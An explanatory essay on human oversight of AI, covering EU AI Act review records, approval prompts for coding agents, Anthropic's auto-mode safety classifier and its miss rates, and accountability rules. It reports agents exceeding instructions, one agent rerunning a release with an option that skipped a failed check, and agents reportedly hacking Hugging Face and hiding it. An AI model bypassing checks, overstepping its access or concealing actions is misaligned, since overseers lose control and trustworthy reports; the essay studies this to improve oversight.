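Green's central complaint still holds despite these replies. Article 14 requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and a court could one day interpret this as requiring results. But neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A provider could supply the manual, the warning and the stop button, and a deployer could appoint a trained manager with full authority, yet neither might know whether the manager makes the decisions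 better or worse. The Joint Research Centre's professionals had relevant experience and were free to disagree, but they did not prevent the discrimination.

### Records that would show a real review

An organisation can measure how well its overseers perform, and doing so would also help it prove to a court that its review was genuine. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams tend to produce an organisational chart. It recommends instead recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers an intervention, where a case goes next, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

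Those records establish that somebody could have intervened. Showing that the person really reviewed a given case takes more.

| Record | What it helps to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written power to refuse, and how managers treated past refusals | The reviewer was free to disagree | Whether they looked |
| Which documents the reviewer opened, and for how long | The review was physically possible | Whether they were paying attention |
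| The reviewer's own view, saved before the score appears | A judgement the score had not yet influenced | Whether that judgement was any good |
| Reasons for overrides and for a random sample of agreements | What the reviewer relied on | Whether they made up the reason afterwards |
| Results on test cases with known answers | How often the reviewer corrects errors and spoils right answers | How they behave when errors are rarer |

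The timing record is the easiest to collect. It can show that a reviewer didn't read a file, since nobody reads 30 pages in 20 seconds, but it proves very little about whether they did, because a file can stay open while the reviewer is on a break. Asking reviewers for reasons on a sample of their agreements with the model means that agreeing, like disagreeing, takes some effort, which matters given the findings of *Bias in the Loop*.

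Test cases come closest to what Green wants. Suppose a bank takes old applications whose outcomes it knows and puts them in a manager's queue, 40 with a wrong recommendation and 100 with a right one. The manager corrects 12 of the wrong ones (30%) and overturns 3 of the right ones (3%). By the earlier formula, this manager improves decisions only if more than about 9% of the recommendations they see are wrong. If the model's error rate is 5%, the bank should send the manager fewer cases, chosen because the model is more likely to be wrong on them. With only 40 errors in the test, the true correction rate could plausibly be between 18% and 45%, so the bank would need to repeat the test.

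Article 26 generally requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Those logs may not record what the reviewer did, and six months is often too short. An employer that deletes its hiring records after six months can't compare them with the recruits' performance a year later, or use them to show a rejected applicant's lawyer that someone read the application.

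## AI agents: approving, monitoring and answering for their actions

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal by reading files, writing code and running commands. A programmer who supervises one may have to make hundreds of decisions a day, most of them tiny, whereas a hiring manager who reviews job applications might make a few dozen.

Suppose a developer at an online marketplace tells an agent that the checkout page charges Irish customers the wrong tax. The agent searches the code, finds an outdated rate and proposes to change the file. It then proposes one command to run the tests and another to correct past orders in the live database. For each proposal, a permission rule or an automatic check determines whether it goes ahead, stops or waits for the developer's approval. When the agent finishes, a colleague reads the changed code and accepts it into the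 marketplace's main version.

Each action the agent proposes is a baseline recommendation, and the developer deviates from it by refusing. The developer signs off on a single action by approving it and on the finished work by accepting the code. The deviation flag is harder to find. An automatic check that stops only the database command serves as one because it marks that command as unusual, which a prompt shown before every command can't do.

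The colleague's sign-off also comes too late for some actions. The colleague can reject a wrong tax rate before any customer pays it, but can't stop a database command that ran an hour earlier, and may not see that command in the code.

### From approving to interrupting

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, for a long time asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions and found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used the tool about 750 times.

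Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction.

These users let commands run without their approval, though they can still stop the agent. This moved them from in the loop to on the loop. They may still approve the finished code.

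The interruptions suggest that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention. But interruptions may have risen partly because users who no longer approve each action can't stop the agent by refusing approval, so they have more need to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten, or they may give the agent harder tasks. As *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges, the default settings required manual approval, so some of the shift may be users changing the settings to suit themselves.

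An interruption rate can't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. A developer may stop the agent because it is about to delete something, or because they want to rename a variable. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, beyond Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching an uneventful display, but the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

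On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent is unsure what the developer wants, but not when it has confidently misunderstood.

### Do people read the prompts?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. Like the Spanish police officers' 95% agreement rate, the number alone is weak evidence of that, because most commands are probably harmless.

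Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

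Developers might be more careful with their own code than the paid testers were with somebody else's, or less careful when nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make automatic review the default. But even if the true catch rate were well above the measured 13.6%, manual approval would not look like a strong safeguard.

People treat plans differently from individual commands. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan is shorter than the commands that carry it out, and developers can check it against what they want, which they know better than anyone else. Judging a shell command takes technical knowledge and close reading, and a developer may bring neither after dozens of prompts.

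Many users have also given standing permissions that leave little to approve. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking. Most of those rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

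### An automatic reviewer

Anthropic's alternative to the prompts is "auto mode", in which a second AI model, known as a classifier, reviews the agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version Anthropic introduced in March 2026. A fixed rule allows actions that only read information. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the developer can inspect and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, goes to the classifier.

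The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons through the same information before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive rationalisation can't influence its decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is instructed to find a safer way. The developer becomes involved only if the agent asks, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier therefore has the authority to deviate as well as to raise a deviation flag, whereas in the earlier cases the authority to deviate usually belonged to a person.

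Anthropic has published several error rates for it. The first three rows come from the March account and the last two from August.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions in employees' sessions | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | – |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% | – |
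| Invented attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | – |

The 17% is the most informative figure for everyday use because it comes from real cases, but with only 52 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

When dangerous actions are rare, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can also mean that most of the actions stopped are harmless. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the March rates, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and about 40 harmless ones. If both kinds of error were equally bad, it would do more good than harm only if more than about one action in 200 was dangerous, by the earlier formula for when review helps. But missing a dangerous action is worse, because the marketplace may lose its order history, while after a false alarm the agent usually just has to try again.

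In the tester experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed. Adding those refusals would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, so people clicking through prompts added almost nothing to the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the comparison excludes sessions the safety systems didn't flag.

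Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Its March account says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually reviews every action carefully. In the August announcement, Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The arithmetic of approval

Careful review takes a share of the developer's time that is easy to calculate:

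share of time = agents × prompts per hour × seconds per prompt ÷ 3,600.

Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Suppose each agent produces 30 prompts an hour, or 600 a week. The hourly rate is invented, as are the figures that follow.

| Time spent on each prompt | Weekly review, one agent | Weekly review, three agents at once |
|---|---|---|
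| 4 seconds | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
| 30 seconds | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| 1 minute | 10 hours | 30 hours |

With three agents and a minute per prompt, the developer would need 30 hours to review 20 hours of work. The agents would have to wait, or the developer would have to read faster. At 30 prompts an hour, a developer also passes 50 prompts in less than two hours, and after that point the testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands.

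Reading prompts faster saves less time than it seems to, because the developer also catches fewer dangerous commands. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful developer who takes 30 seconds per prompt and catches 80% of the dangerous commands would spend about 10 hours for each one caught. A hasty developer who takes 4 seconds and catches 13.6%, as the testers did, would spend about 8 hours per catch and let through more than six dangerous commands in seven.

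Sending a person only the classifier's alarms would take far less of their time. Reading 10,000 prompts at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours, while spending a whole minute on each of the 48 alarms in the earlier example takes 48 minutes. However, nobody would see the two dangerous actions that the classifier missed, which is the usual drawback of reviewing only flagged cases.

### Who answers for an agent

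A company can change who approves an agent's actions by changing a setting, but that doesn't determine who is accountable for those actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, says that organisations deploying agents and the people overseeing them remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests that, within an organisation, leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams set minimum protections, and users follow the rules and report problems.

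Under that division, the marketplace's developer would answer for following the rules, and its managers for deciding to let an agent access live orders. This resembles the British regime for senior bank managers, but IMDA's framework is guidance and carries no penalty of its own.

IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent actions becomes impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints and regularly auditing whether those approvals still work. It suggests treating very short response times and a low override rate as warning signs, though a low override rate proves little by itself. Occasionally planting a dangerous command, as Anthropic did with its testers, would be a better check than either.

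California has a binding but narrower rule. The governor approved California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, in October 2025. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose a marketplace's AI agent runs a database command that wipes one seller's order history, and the seller sues. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the marketplace can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. The marketplace can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that something else caused the seller's losses, or that the agent's developer shares the fault.

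AB 316 doesn't make the marketplace pay for every mistake its agent makes, either. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. A court might therefore ask whether a careful company would have let an agent change live orders without anyone's approval, and the answer could depend on the permission settings. The law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have rejected the autonomy defence even without the statute. If so, the statute mainly means that the injured person doesn't have to argue against that defence.

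Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* puts its requirements on the model instead of on a person. It would require Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand, as BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports. A model would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, even if it completed the task. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 for six weeks of public comment. The code should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

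The rule about failure addresses a habit of coding agents. In one of the incidents Anthropic describes, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. An agent trained on Microsoft's code should stop and report that it couldn't finish.

A model's acceptance of shutdown matters most to someone on the loop. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the discussion urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to hide what they had done. But a model that always stops when told to offers little protection if nobody is watching it, and the promise doesn't give the seller anybody to sue. Microsoft also has to train its models to accept shutdown and test whether they do.

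### Which actions still need a person's approval?

The case against approving every action rests on the arithmetic and the tester experiment. One person can't carefully read everything that several agents propose, and asking them to try uses up the attention they need for the few important prompts. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's usage study, reports that the company wants policymakers to focus on making intervention possible rather than on imposing rigid controls. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but IMDA, which doesn't have that interest, reaches a similar view of continuous oversight.

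This argument is much weaker for actions that nobody can undo. A developer who is on the loop can restore a file an hour after the agent ruined it, but noticing an hour later that the agent has paid the wrong supplier or deleted the only copy of a database may be no use.

The classifier's mistakes are another reason to ask the user. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had told the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows what they meant, and asking them takes a few seconds.

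The two arguments are compatible as long as irreversible actions are rare and the system can recognise them. If one action in 200 is irreversible, 10,000 actions produce 50 prompts, which a person can read properly. But IMDA counts sending messages and making payments as irreversible, and an agent that answers customers' emails mostly sends messages. Requiring approval for every email would again produce too many prompts for a person to read properly. A company might instead approve the standard replies beforehand and require a person's approval only for unusual replies or for refunds above a set amount.

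IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, need no engineer. The person who made the request confirms the solution, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases of new software to live systems.

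Approval isn't the only way to control a dangerous action, as that last group shows. The marketplace could give its agent a password that lets it read live orders but not change them. Because this limit is set beforehand, it works even if the developer is tired and the classifier is wrong. IMDA prefers such limits to written instructions, which an agent may fail to follow. But the limit makes the agent less useful, since somebody else has to correct the Irish orders.

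Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, shows how one approval can reduce later oversight. It needs no approval to read files. Permission to edit them lasts for one session, but permission to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or a command. A developer who approves a harmless command on Monday may therefore lose the chance to review a riskier version on Friday. Tencent requires fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious, but this again depends on an automatic check detecting the difference.

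CodeBuddy also explains complex commands and any side effects in plain language before asking for approval. The marketplace's developer would be more likely to catch a mistake after reading that the command would rewrite 4,200 past orders in the live database and that the last backup was three days old. The command alone might be a single line of code that looks much like the 40 the developer has already approved that afternoon.
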